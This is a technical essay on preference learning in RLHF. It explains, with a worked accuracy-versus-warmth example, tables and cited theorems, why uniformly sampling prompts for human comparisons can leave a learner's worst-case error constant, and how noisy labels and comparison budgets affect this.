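# Why more uniformly sampled comparisons may not help a preference learner, and how to allocate a limited comparison budget

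## What does a learner choose when it buys a comparison?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what people want from their choices between options. A person sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The program uses many such marks to infer a score, which can then rank answers that nobody has compared. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define, such as helpfulness or tact. Its best-known use is in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each mark takes money or time to collect, so whoever collects them has to decide which comparisons to request.

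### From prompts to a policy

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors wrote. They then gathered about 33,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in), sampled several responses to each, and asked the contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. They used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the model trained by imitation until the reward model gave its responses higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The resulting model is a policy, a rule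 that gives a response for every prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Developers now use both methods alongside other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on math problems whose answers a program can check, but they still rely on comparisons for qualities that no program can check.

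Human comparisons are also expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI model's judgement at less than one cent. At ten dollars each, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost $330,000. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, call the cost of preference data the bottleneck in learning from human feedback, especially in fields where only experts can judge. AI judges only partly solve the problem. Lambert finds that their labels are less noisy than human ones but more systematically biased, and that companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

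### What one purchase contains

The *learner* is the program, together with the people running it, that decides what to ask and fits a reward to the answers. A *context* is the situation in which the learner asks about two options, such as a prompt to a language model. An *action* is an option available in that context, such as a response to the prompt. Each *comparison* the learner buys consists of a context, two actions and a label recording which action the labeller preferred. The learner has a *budget* of $T$ comparisons and picks contexts from a *pool* of $N$.

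A learner can choose carefully which comparisons to buy because it loses nothing by showing labellers bad responses or odd prompts. Only its final policy will face users. A shop that tests two product rankings on live customers, by contrast, loses sales whenever it shows the worse one. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this separation, giving the learner full control during labelling but none afterwards.

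### How a label depends on reward

Measuring how much a comparison helps the learner requires a model of how labellers answer. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden reward and that the labeller's choice depends noisily on the difference between two rewards. The theory usually also assumes that the reward is linear. Each pair of context $x$ and action $a$ has a known list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(x,a)$, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $r^*(x,a) = \phi(x,a)\cdot\theta^*$. The learner tries to estimate the weights $\theta^*$. For a language model, the features can be the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer.

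Write $z = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,a')$ for the *feature difference* between two actions in the same context. Then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } a') = \sigma(z\cdot\theta^*), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The quantity $z\cdot\theta^*$ is the *margin*, the difference in true reward between the two responses, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into a preference probability. Anything the two responses share cancels out of $z$. If a prompt raises the reward of every response by the same amount, comparisons on that prompt can't reveal the increase, but it also doesn't affect which response is better.

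Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and warmth, with true weights $\theta^* = (1, 0.5)$. (Features computed by a real network don't have such clear names.) One response scores 3 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and the other scores 2 for both. Their rewards are 4 and 3, so the feature difference is $z = (1, 0)$ and the margin is 1. Since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, a labeller prefers the better response about 73% of the time. The labeller would be equally likely to prefer either response if the margin were 0, and would prefer the better one about 95% of the time if it were 3.

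The learner sees only labels and has to work backwards. It looks for the weights under which the labels it received would have been most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. With $y_s = 1$ when the labeller preferred the first action in comparison $s$, and $y_s = 0$ otherwise, this amounts to minimising the log-loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{s=1}^{T}\Big[\,y_s \log \sigma(z_s\cdot\theta) + (1-y_s)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_s\cdot\theta)\big)\Big].$$

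The loss is largest for confident mistakes. A fitted margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 when the label agrees with it and 1.31 when it does not. For a fitted margin of 3, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05. Suppose the learner buys 100 labels on the toy pair and the better response wins 73 of them. The best-fitting margin is $\log(73/27) \approx 0.99$, close to the truth. If the better response had won all 100, the loss would keep falling as the fitted margin grew, so no finite margin would be best. Theorists avoid this by limiting the length of $\theta$ in advance, as *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does. The limit can matter with small budgets, because a small number of labels is quite likely to all agree.

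Both assumptions simplify a good deal. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, hold the features fixed for the analysis but acknowledge that InstructGPT's training could change them too. Mehta, Neopane and their co-authors call the linear model with known features unrealistic for that reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. If half the labellers like long answers and half like short ones, the Bradley–Terry model uses a single reward for all of them and treats their disagreement as noise. These simplifications make it possible to calculate exactly what each comparison adds.

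### Which prompt, which pair, and whether to ask again

For each comparison it buys, the learner chooses a context from the pool and two actions to compare in that context. It also chooses whether to label a new pair or buy another label for a pair that already has one.

In practice, the context is usually chosen at random. Under *uniform sampling*, every prompt in a pool of $N$ has the same probability, $1/N$, of being drawn each time. Das and colleagues describe this as the practice in most implementations of RLHF and cite InstructGPT as an example. Developers assemble the pool to resemble what users will later ask, so it is sensible to draw from it at random. But sampling prompts uniformly can cover the different kinds of prompt very unevenly. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted InstructGPT's prompts by purpose, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 1.9% asked it to extract information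 from a text. A thousand uniform draws from such a pool would include about 456 generation prompts and 19 extraction prompts. The developers had also removed near-duplicates and allowed at most 200 prompts per user before sampling, so even a random sample reflects some deliberate choices about coverage.

Actions are harder to choose purely at random. A random string of words is a possible response to any prompt, but a labeller would reject it every time, so the learner would learn almost nothing. The learner therefore generally samples several plausible responses from a language model and chooses a pair from them. It may also ask the labeller to rank all of them. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons from one prompt, though Ouyang and colleagues found these comparisons so strongly correlated that shuffling them together as if they were independent made a reward model overfit.

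A learner might request a second label for the same pair because one label is weak evidence. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This figure includes cases where both labellers picked the worse response, so it isn't comparable to the 73% in the toy example. If every pair had the same margin and the labellers answered independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picked the better response about 84% of the time, which implies a margin of roughly 1.6. A single label would still be wrong about one time in six. A second label reduces that error for one pair but uses a comparison that could have gone to another.

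Much of the theory concerns a learner that leaves only the first of these decisions, the choice of context, to chance. Das and colleagues define a *uniform learner* as one that draws its $T$ contexts uniformly at random, compares two actions it chooses in each, fits a reward by maximum likelihood, and then takes the action with the highest fitted reward in every context. They proved that this learner's worst-case error can stay constant as its budget grows, as long as the budget stays far smaller than the pool.

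### Two ways to score the result

"Worst-case error" needs a definition, because much of the argument over uniform sampling turns on it. Let $\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi(x)$ the action it takes in context $x$. The loss in that context is the reward of the best available action minus the reward of the chosen one:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_a r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,\pi(x)).$$

The *worst-case gap* is the largest value of $\Delta(x)$ over all contexts. The *average gap* is the mean of $\Delta(x)$ over the contexts that the policy meets in use. Imagine a pool of 1,000 prompts, all equally common in use, and two policies:

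- Policy A picks the best response to 999 prompts and, on the last one, a response that is worse by 2. Its worst-case gap is 2 and its average gap is 0.002.
- Policy B picks a response that is worse by 0.1 on every prompt. Its worst-case gap and its average gap are both 0.1.

A is fifty times better than B on average, but B is twenty times better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues measure the average gap. Das and colleagues measure the worst case, as do Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, who point out that this is the stronger standard. The average of a set of losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so a small worst-case gap guarantees a small average gap whatever users ask, while a small average gap can hide a large worst-case one. Whether the stronger standard is worth using depends on the prompt where A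 fails. Few people would mind if that prompt asks for a limerick, but if it asks about the dose of a medicine, the average is a poor guide to the harm.

### What a set of comparisons measures

In the toy example, $\theta^*$ consists of two unknown weights, one for accuracy and one for warmth. Suppose the learner has collected 100 comparisons, and in all of them the two responses differed by one point of accuracy and had equal warmth, so every $z$ equals $(1,0)$. Every term of the log-loss then multiplies the warmth weight by zero, so the labels don't depend on it. The learner can estimate the accuracy weight, and another thousand comparisons of this kind would make that estimate more precise, but they would provide no information about the warmth weight.

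The *information matrix* keeps the accounts for this in any number of dimensions. In its simplest form it is the sum of the products of each feature difference with itself,

$$V = \sum_{s=1}^{T} z_s z_s^\top,$$

and for the 100 comparisons above it has 100 in the accuracy position and zeros everywhere else. To measure how uncertain the learner is about a feature difference $z$ that interests it, theorists use $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$, after adding a small constant to the diagonal of $V$ so that the inverse exists. With a constant of 1, the uncertainty comes to 0.10 for a difference in accuracy and 1.0 for a difference in warmth. Had the learner spent 50 comparisons on each, both figures would be 0.14. For a small loss of precision in one direction it would have gained a sevenfold improvement in the other. Trade-offs of this sort are the subject of optimal design, a classical branch of statistics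 from which, according to Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, many existing rules for choosing comparisons take their criteria.

A second version of the matrix accounts for label noise by multiplying each term by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first action wins. This factor is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely to win, about 0.20 at a margin of 1, and under 0.05 at a margin of 3, where the label is almost certain in advance. In the toy example, the 100 accuracy comparisons have a weighted total of 19.7, which gives the fitted accuracy weight a standard error of $1/\sqrt{19.7}$, or about 0.23. Halving that error would take 400 comparisons in total.

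Prompts affect these sums only through their feature differences. Two prompts on unrelated subjects can have feature differences that point in the same direction, so a label on one improves the learner's choice on the other, and the learner doesn't need labels on both. The 100 comparisons of accuracy don't improve its choice on a prompt whose responses differ mainly in warmth, however many prompts those comparisons covered.

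## Why can the worst mistake survive more uniformly sampled comparisons?

Das and colleagues built their theorem on a blind spot like the one that comparisons of accuracy leave about warmth. They released a first version with a complete proof in 2024 and published the final version in 2025 at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. In the final version, they assert that for some set of contexts, set of actions and true weights $\theta^*$, a uniform learner with budget $T \ll N$ has a worst-case gap of $\Omega(1)$ with high probability.

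The symbol $\ll$ means "much smaller than". A gap of $\Omega(1)$ stays above some fixed positive constant for all $T$ in that range. The probability is over the random draw of contexts and the randomness in the labels.

The theorem is an existence claim, proved by constructing one problem, so it implies nothing about a typical pool of prompts. Das and colleagues conclude only that the uniform learner's performance "may not increase with an increasing budget". In 2024 they made an even weaker claim, that the learner fails at some budget $T$, which doesn't rule out improvement at a larger budget. The construction in the proof does support the stronger claim, though, because its contexts and weights depend on $N$ and not on $T$. The learner therefore fails on the same problem at every budget that is small compared with the pool.

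### A pool with one unusual prompt

The problem has $N$ contexts, two features and only two actions per context, $a$ and $a'$. In $N-1$ of the contexts, which Das and colleagues call good, the feature difference between $a$ and $a'$ is the same. One bad context, $b$, has a different one:

$$z_{\text{good}} = (1,\,0), \qquad z_b = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

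The positive number $\alpha$ is the length of $\theta^*$ and sets the scale of the rewards.

Suppose again that the two features are accuracy and warmth, and that there are 999 factual questions and one message from someone whose father has just died. On each factual question, response $a$ is one point more accurate than $a'$ and equally warm. On the message, $a$ is half a point less accurate than $a'$ but 0.87 points warmer. Under the true weights, one point of warmth is worth 1.73 points of accuracy.

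Multiplying out the margins gives

$$z_{\text{good}}\cdot\theta^* = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad z_b\cdot\theta^* = \alpha\left(-\frac14+\frac34\right) = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

So $a$ is better than $a'$ by the same amount in every context. The learner can't use the rule "always pick $a$", though, because $a$ and $a'$ are only names for the two responses to each prompt. It has to judge responses by their features, and the better response is more accurate in the good contexts but warmer in $b$.

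### From the draws to the wrong weights

The proof considers the case where two events both occur. First, all $T$ draws land on good contexts. Each draw does so with probability $1-1/N$, so all of them do with probability $(1-1/N)^T$. Second, every labeller prefers the better response. In a good context, a labeller does so with probability $\sigma(\alpha/2)$, so the probability for all $T$ labels is $\sigma(\alpha/2)^T$.

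When both happen, every feature difference in the data is $(1,0)$ and every label favours $a$. The log-loss then shrinks to

$$L(\theta) = T\log\left(1+e^{-\theta_1}\right),$$

where $\theta_1$ is the fitted weight on accuracy. The weight on warmth has dropped out. Since the loss keeps falling as $\theta_1$ rises, the learner makes $\theta_1$ as large as it can. Das and colleagues allow it weights of length at most $\alpha$, the true length, and the way to get the largest first coordinate out of a vector of fixed length is to spend all of the length there. The fit is therefore

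$$\hat\theta = (\alpha,\ 0).$$

(The 2024 text has an extra factor of $\alpha$ in the exponent of the loss. The loss still falls as $\theta_1$ rises, so the minimiser is the same.)

This step shows why the proof needs unanimous labels. If one of 50 labels had gone the other way, the best accuracy weight would be $\log 49 \approx 3.9$. If the length limit were well above that, it would not bind, and many different warmth weights would fit the labels equally well. Whether the policy got $b$ right would then depend on how the software broke the tie. With unanimous labels there is no tie, because the limit forces the warmth weight to zero.

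The fitted margin is $\alpha$ in every good context. This is twice the true value but has the right sign, so the policy picks $a$ there. On $b$ the fitted margin is $z_b\cdot\hat\theta = -\alpha/2$, so the policy picks $a'$ and loses $\alpha/2$.

It remains to make the two events likely, and Das and colleagues do this through their choice of scale. They set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, which makes the true margin $\log(N-1)$ and the chance of a correct label

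$$\sigma(\log(N-1)) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{N-1}} = 1-\frac1N.$$

A wrong label is now exactly as rare as a draw of $b$. The two events together have probability

$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{2T} \ \ge\ 1-\frac{2T}{N},$$

which is close to 1 whenever $T$ is much smaller than $N$.

### The same argument as a picture

If we draw the vectors as arrows from a common point, the good contexts' feature difference points due east, and that of $b$ points 120 degrees anticlockwise from it. The true weights $\theta^*$ lie halfway between them, 60 degrees from each. A margin is positive when the weights and the feature difference are less than 90 degrees apart, so both margins are positive under $\theta^*$.

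Any weights that point within 90 degrees of east rank the good contexts correctly. To rank $b$ correctly as well, they must point between 30 and 90 degrees, which covers only a third of those directions. From comparisons in good contexts, the learner can infer that the weights point into the eastern half, but not where in that half. When the labels are unanimous, maximum likelihood gives due east, which is 30 degrees from the nearest direction that ranks $b$ correctly.

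In the final version of their paper, Das and colleagues sketch the argument for any pair of feature differences whose dot product $z_b\cdot z_{\text{good}}$ is negative, with $\theta^*$ bisecting the angle between them, so the angle doesn't have to be 120 degrees.

### A thousand prompts

With $N = 1{,}000$, the scale is $\alpha = 2\log 999 \approx 13.8$ and every true margin is about 6.9. The table shows results for one pool as the budget grows. Its last two columns give the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$ from the previous section for a learner that has drawn only good contexts, again with 1 added to the diagonal of $V$.

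| Budget $T$ | Probability of the failure in the proof | Worst-case gap when it happens | Uncertainty in good contexts | Uncertainty on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 6.9 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 6.9 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 6.9 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Doubling the number of comparisons from 25 to 50 does not change the gap. The extra labels reduce uncertainty about the accuracy weight by more than a quarter, but the learner was already choosing correctly wherever accuracy determines the right choice. The uncertainty on $b$ hardly changes, and it can never fall below 0.866, the length of the warmth part of $z_b$, however many good contexts the learner samples.

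The second column does fall, so a larger budget still helps somewhat. Each additional draw has a one in a thousand chance of hitting $b$, and one hit is usually enough. If a single comparison among the 50 is on $b$ and the labeller prefers $a$, the best fit moves from due east to about 51 degrees, and the policy is then right everywhere. The uniform learner therefore corrects its worst mistake in one jump, when it happens to draw $b$, and more data on the other 999 contexts doesn't help correct it.

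The gap doesn't depend on $T$, but it grows with $N$. A pool of 10,000 prompts has $\alpha \approx 18.4$ and a gap of 9.2, and the learner could use 250 comparisons and still fail with probability 0.95. Das and colleagues need the scale to rise because more draws create more chances for a wrong label, so each label must be more reliable. At $N = 1{,}000$, labellers already have to pick the better response 99.9% of the time, far more often than InstructGPT's contractors did, and noisier labels change the analysis.

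The fitted model is also confidently wrong on $b$, where it gives $a$ a 0.1% chance of winning and the true chance is 99.9%. The learner could not tell from the fitted probability that it should check $b$, but it could tell from the information matrix. The uncertainty in the last column depends only on which comparisons the learner has made, so the learner can compute it without any label on $b$. Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a learner could explore by comparing whichever pair its past comparisons cover worst, and an active rule can choose contexts the same way.

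### Would a better way of fitting the reward help?

Removing the cap on the length of the weights doesn't fix the mistake, even though the cap forces the warmth weight to zero. Many developers use no such cap. They run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and stop at some point. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) compares the two procedures when the loss has no minimum, as happens with unanimous labels. It proves that if either gradient descent or the path of capped solutions, as the cap grows, converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. This matters because a policy that picks the action with the highest reward depends only on the direction of the weights.

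In this problem the result is easy to check by hand. Every gradient descent update is a multiple of $(1,0)$, so the warmth weight never changes. A learner that starts from zero therefore puts weight only on accuracy from the first update. One that starts with a positive warmth weight $w$, perhaps inherited from earlier training, ranks $b$ correctly for as long as its accuracy weight stays below $1.73w$. Further training on the same unanimous labels slowly pushes the accuracy weight past this limit, however large $w$ is, so a good starting point can only delay the mistake.

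Another idea is to make the learner pessimistic, so that it scores each action by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues had proved that this helps in a problem with one context and four actions. For a particular way of sampling the comparisons, the greedy policy's expected gap under maximum likelihood stays at 0.1 or more for any number of samples above one, while the pessimistic learner's gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. Constant gaps under maximum likelihood were therefore already known when Das and colleagues wrote. They describe as new their proof that uniform sampling of contexts can cause one.

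Pessimism works when there is a safe, well-measured response to choose, and $b$ may not have one. The proof fixes only feature differences, so we can place the features of the two responses to $b$ at $z_b/2$ and $-z_b/2$. The learner is then equally uncertain about both responses, so it deducts the same amount from both scores and still picks the wrong one.

No fitting method can be reliable here. Consider a second possible set of true weights, $\alpha(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, under which people dislike warmth as strongly as they like it under the first. The margin in good contexts is still $\alpha/2$, so labels from good contexts have the same probabilities under both sets of weights. But on $b$, $a'$ is now the better response, by $\alpha$. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains the general proposition that if two possible worlds generate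 data with the same probabilities but call for different actions, any procedure errs with probability at least one half in one of them, because its probabilities of choosing each action can't add up to more than 1. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't change this bound.

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $T = 50$, a uniform learner has a 0.95 probability of never drawing $b$. However it uses its labels, it chooses wrongly on $b$ with probability at least 0.475 under one of the two sets of weights, and the resulting loss is at least 6.9. This bound is lower than the 0.90 in the table, but it applies to every learner that draws contexts uniformly, whether or not it uses maximum likelihood, and it doesn't require unanimous labels.

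The same proposition lists three ways to avoid this problem: a direct and reliable statement of the preference, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible. For this learner, the first two amount to requesting a comparison that involves warmth. The third could be knowing in advance that people value warmth at least as much as accuracy. The best fit with unanimous labels would then weight the two features equally, pointing at 45 degrees, and the policy would get $b$ right without any label on it.

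### Why a free choice of responses does not help

Das and colleagues let the uniform learner choose which two actions to compare, but the choice doesn't help in this problem because each context has only two actions, $a$ and $a'$. The learner can compare them in either order. Reversing the order flips both the sign of $z$ and the meaning of the label, so it adds exactly the same term to the loss. The learner can also compare an action with itself, but then $z = 0$ and the label gives no information. Even if the learner studied all its earlier labels before each choice, it could not collect more informative data.

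Having more responses wouldn't necessarily change this. If each factual question had ten candidate responses that differed in accuracy but were equally warm, all 45 possible pairs would measure accuracy. Adding one response with a different level of warmth to each factual question would let the learner measure warmth without ever seeing $b$. A developer who samples all the candidates from one model with one style may well get equally warm responses that differ in accuracy, but whether real response sets are like this is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

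Choosing which pairs to compare can help when some pairs within a context reveal more than others. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) studied how to learn which of several language models should answer a given prompt. Prompts arrive at random, as they do for a uniform learner, and the experimenter chooses only which two models to compare on each. They chose pairs according to how uncertain the two models' relative performance was. In simulations and on three benchmark datasets, this rule identified the best models with fewer comparisons than choosing pairs uniformly. This result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because they measure average loss over prompts and vary only how pairs are chosen, while prompts still arrive at random.

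The opposite case, in which only the choice of context matters, also occurs outside preference learning. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) studies learners that observe a noisy reward for a single action instead of comparing two. Its hard example for randomly drawn contexts resembles the one above. In every context, all the actions except one reveal the same feature, with zero reward, so the learner has only one action worth trying and gains nothing from choosing actions. Letting it also choose contexts reduces the complexity term in the sample bound by a factor of order $d$, the number of features. The weakness of random contexts therefore doesn't come from comparisons or the logistic function.

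### When the angle changes

The proof depends on the angle between the two feature differences. Suppose the better response to $b$ were half a point *more* accurate than the other, as well as warmer, so that $z_b = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The angle with the good contexts is now 60 degrees. Most of the proof still holds. The learner still draws only good contexts with high probability, the labels still agree, and the fit is still $(\alpha, 0)$. But the fitted margin on $b$ is now $+\alpha/2$, so the policy picks the better response and the worst-case gap is zero. The learner still learns nothing about warmth, but it gets $b$ right because the better response is also more accurate. At exactly 90 degrees, the fitted margin would be zero and the fit would favor neither response.

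An unusual prompt therefore causes the failure only if the features that the learner has measured favour the wrong response and a feature it hasn't measured outweighs them.

A different step of the argument fails if the two kinds of context share a direction, so that some ordinary prompts also involve warmth. For example, $b$ could stay the same while a tenth of the factual questions have equally accurate responses that differ by one point of warmth, so that $z = (0,1)$. Fifty uniform draws then include at least one of these questions with probability above 0.99. When they do, the loss depends on both weights, and $(\alpha,0)$ no longer minimises it. Even if only one of the 50 comparisons concerns warmth, the best fit with unanimous labels turns to about 35 degrees, just past the 30 degrees that $b$ requires. The fit turns this far because of the length limit. Once the accuracy weight is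 large, increasing it further barely lowers the loss on the 49 accuracy comparisons, while the loss on the warmth comparison stays high until the warmth weight is also large.

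## When do more uniform samples start to help, and by which measure?

Until a uniform learner makes its first comparison involving warmth, it can't correct its choice on $b$, and one such comparison is usually enough. The length of the failure therefore depends on how long the first informative draw takes to arrive. Das and colleagues don't calculate this, because their theorem covers only budgets far smaller than the pool, but it follows from a quantity in their proof, the probability that all $T$ draws miss $b$:

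$$P(b \text{ never drawn}) = \left(1-\frac1N\right)^T \approx e^{-T/N}.$$

In a pool of 1,000 prompts, this probability is 61% after 500 draws, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. The average wait for $b$ is 1,000 draws, so the gap stays constant only until the budget is roughly the size of the pool. One comparison on $b$ is still enough that late. If the learner has made 999 comparisons in good contexts and one on $b$, and every label favours the better response, the fitted weights point at about 44 degrees, past the 30 degrees that $b$ requires.

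Two remarks by Das and colleagues about the end of the plateau are a little loose. In their 2024 text, they call the problem trivial once $T > N$, because a learner could then label every context. That is true of a learner that samples the pool without replacement, which misses $b$ with probability $1-T/N$. But the uniform learner they define samples with replacement and still misses $b$ 37% of the time when $T = N$. In the introduction to the final version, they describe the failure as likely whenever the budget is smaller than the number of contexts, a weaker condition than the theorem's "much smaller". When the budget is half the number of contexts, the two events in the proof occur together with probability 0.37.

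### From pool size to the share of useful prompts

How long a uniform learner takes to draw a prompt that measures the missing feature depends on the share $p$ of such contexts in the pool. The size of the pool matters here only because exactly one prompt in it is unusual. If a million prompts included 1,000 with the same feature difference as $b$, the learner would take just as long as it would with one such prompt in a thousand.

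Noisy labels lengthen the plateau, because the learner then needs several labels from those contexts. If it needs $m$ of them, the plateau lasts about $m/p$ comparisons. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $m = 50$, that is 50,000 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 7,000. At ten dollars each, they would cost $500,000, and only about $500 would pay for labels that measure warmth.

Fifty labels is a realistic number when two responses are close. Suppose the margin on prompts like $b$ is 0.5, so a labeller picks the better response 62% of the time. Only these prompts measure warmth, so maximum likelihood can set the warmth weight to make the fitted margin match their labels, as long as the length limit doesn't interfere. The policy is then right on these prompts exactly when most of their labels are right. With 51 labels, the majority is right about 96% of the time. When the margin is 1, the majority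 of just 11 labels is right 95% of the time, and the plateau shrinks to about 11,000 comparisons.

After the plateau, the error in the fitted margin on $b$ under uniform sampling shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{pT}$, so quadrupling the budget halves the error. Uniform sampling is still an inefficient way to learn about warmth. With $p = 0.1\%$, a learner that used half its budget on prompts like $b$ would reach the same precision on them with one five-hundredth of the total comparisons.

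### Waiting for more than one rare prompt

Now suppose the pool of 1,000 contains ten unusual prompts, each the only one that measures some feature, and that a mistake on any of them is equally bad. The worst-case gap does not shrink until the learner has drawn all ten. This takes $N(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10})$, or about 2,930, draws on average, nearly three times the wait for one, and most of that wait is for the last few prompts. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy to complete a set when each contains a random coupon.

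Most older lower bounds on learning from random comparisons are of this kind, but they concern the ranking of a single list. Jarman, Kassab and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Iterative Methods for Online Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a clean version in which every comparison is free of error. To know the exact order of $n$ items, a learner must compare each item with its immediate neighbour in the ranking, because every other item is either above both of them or below both. Those $n-1$ comparisons are also sufficient. For 100 items, their formulas give the following numbers:

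| How the learner gets its comparisons | Comparisons needed for 100 items |
|---|---|
| From someone who already knows the ranking | 99 |
| By choosing each one after seeing earlier answers, as in merge sort | fewer than 700 |
| At random without repeats | about 4,900 on average, out of 4,950 pairs |
| At random with repeats | about 25,600 on average |

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to language models. They state that, for $N$ problems with $K$ candidate solutions each, a learner drawing pairs uniformly needs at least on the order of $NK^2\log K$ comparisons, because it must draw every pair at least once. With eight solutions there are 28 pairs, and drawing them all takes about 110 random draws per problem. They note that a learner that sorts the solutions needs only on the order of $K\log K$ comparisons per problem,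 but must wait for each answer before choosing the next pair, which is awkward when labellers work in batches.

Their argument requires more comparisons than a preference learner needs. By Jarman and colleagues' reasoning, seven of the 28 pairs settle the ranking, and collecting those seven takes about 73 draws on average. That is fewer than the argument requires, though of the same order, but a policy that only has to pick the best solution doesn't need the full ranking. The argument also treats each problem's ranking as unrelated to the others. A learner with shared features can use what it learns on one problem to rank solutions to the next, so the number of comparisons it needs doesn't have to grow in proportion to $N$.

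Shared features don't always make random sampling efficient, though. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study objects at known positions in a $d$-dimensional space, which a person ranks by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Each comparison shows which side of a boundary the ideal point is on, and the exact ranking depends on the few boundaries closest to that point. Random comparisons are unlikely to include them all. By the paper's formula, 100 objects in two dimensions require about 3,500 random comparisons, out of 4,950 possible, for even a 50% chance of determining the ranking. A learner that asks only questions whose answers it can't yet infer needs, on average, a number of comparisons proportional to $d\log n$ for $n$ objects.

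In these bounds, as in Das and colleagues' theorem, random draws miss a few decisive comparisons. But the bounds give the number of comparisons needed for an exact ranking, and they don't imply that the learner stops improving before then. Jarman and colleagues cite an earlier result that about $nC^2$ random pairs are enough to place items within $n/C$ positions of where they belong, on average, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound on the average error. In Das and colleagues' problem, by contrast, the worst mistake doesn't shrink until $b$ is drawn. The learner needs only that one draw, whereas seeing all 1,000 contexts would take about 7,500 draws.

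The remedy is also different. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015) summarises earlier work on ranking under the Bradley–Terry model, in which learners that don't adapt to the answers need on the order of $n^2$ comparisons and choosing pairs uniformly is essentially optimal. When nothing distinguishes the items in advance, a learner has to see some answers before it can choose better questions. In Das and colleagues' problem, the features already show that $b$ is unusual, so the learner could put it on the list before collecting any labels.

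### What happens when labels are noisy?

Das and colleagues' proof works only if every label favours the better response, so they let the scale $\alpha$ grow with $N$. Real labellers don't become more reliable when a developer adds prompts to the pool, so we instead fix $\alpha = 2$ for every pool size. The margin is then 1 in every context, and a labeller picks the better response 73% of the time. The chance that 50 labels all favour the better response, as the proof requires, is less than two in ten million.

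The failure persists for a different reason. Labels from good contexts now move the accuracy weight towards its true value of 1, where the length limit of 2 no longer binds. But they contain no information about the warmth weight, whose true value is 1.73. With an accuracy weight of 1, every warmth weight between $-1.73$ and $1.73$ fits the labels equally well, and the policy gets $b$ right only if the learner happens to pick one above 0.58, in the top third of the range.

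In practice, the tie is often broken by a ridge penalty, which adds a small multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. Another method is to choose the shortest weight vector among those that fit equally well. Both set the warmth weight to zero, since any other value adds length without improving the fit. The fitted margin on $b$ is then minus half the accuracy weight, so the policy picks the wrong response on $b$ whenever the accuracy weight is positive, as it should be.

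More labels from good contexts make this mistake more certain. The table follows a learner with a ridge penalty and a pool of 1,000, for as long as it hasn't drawn $b$. (The budgets are odd numbers, which rules out ties.)

| Labels, all from good contexts | Chance of being right on good contexts and wrong on $b$ | Worst-case gap | Expected average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.13 |
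| 11 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.049 |
| 51 | over 0.999 | 1 | 0.0012 |

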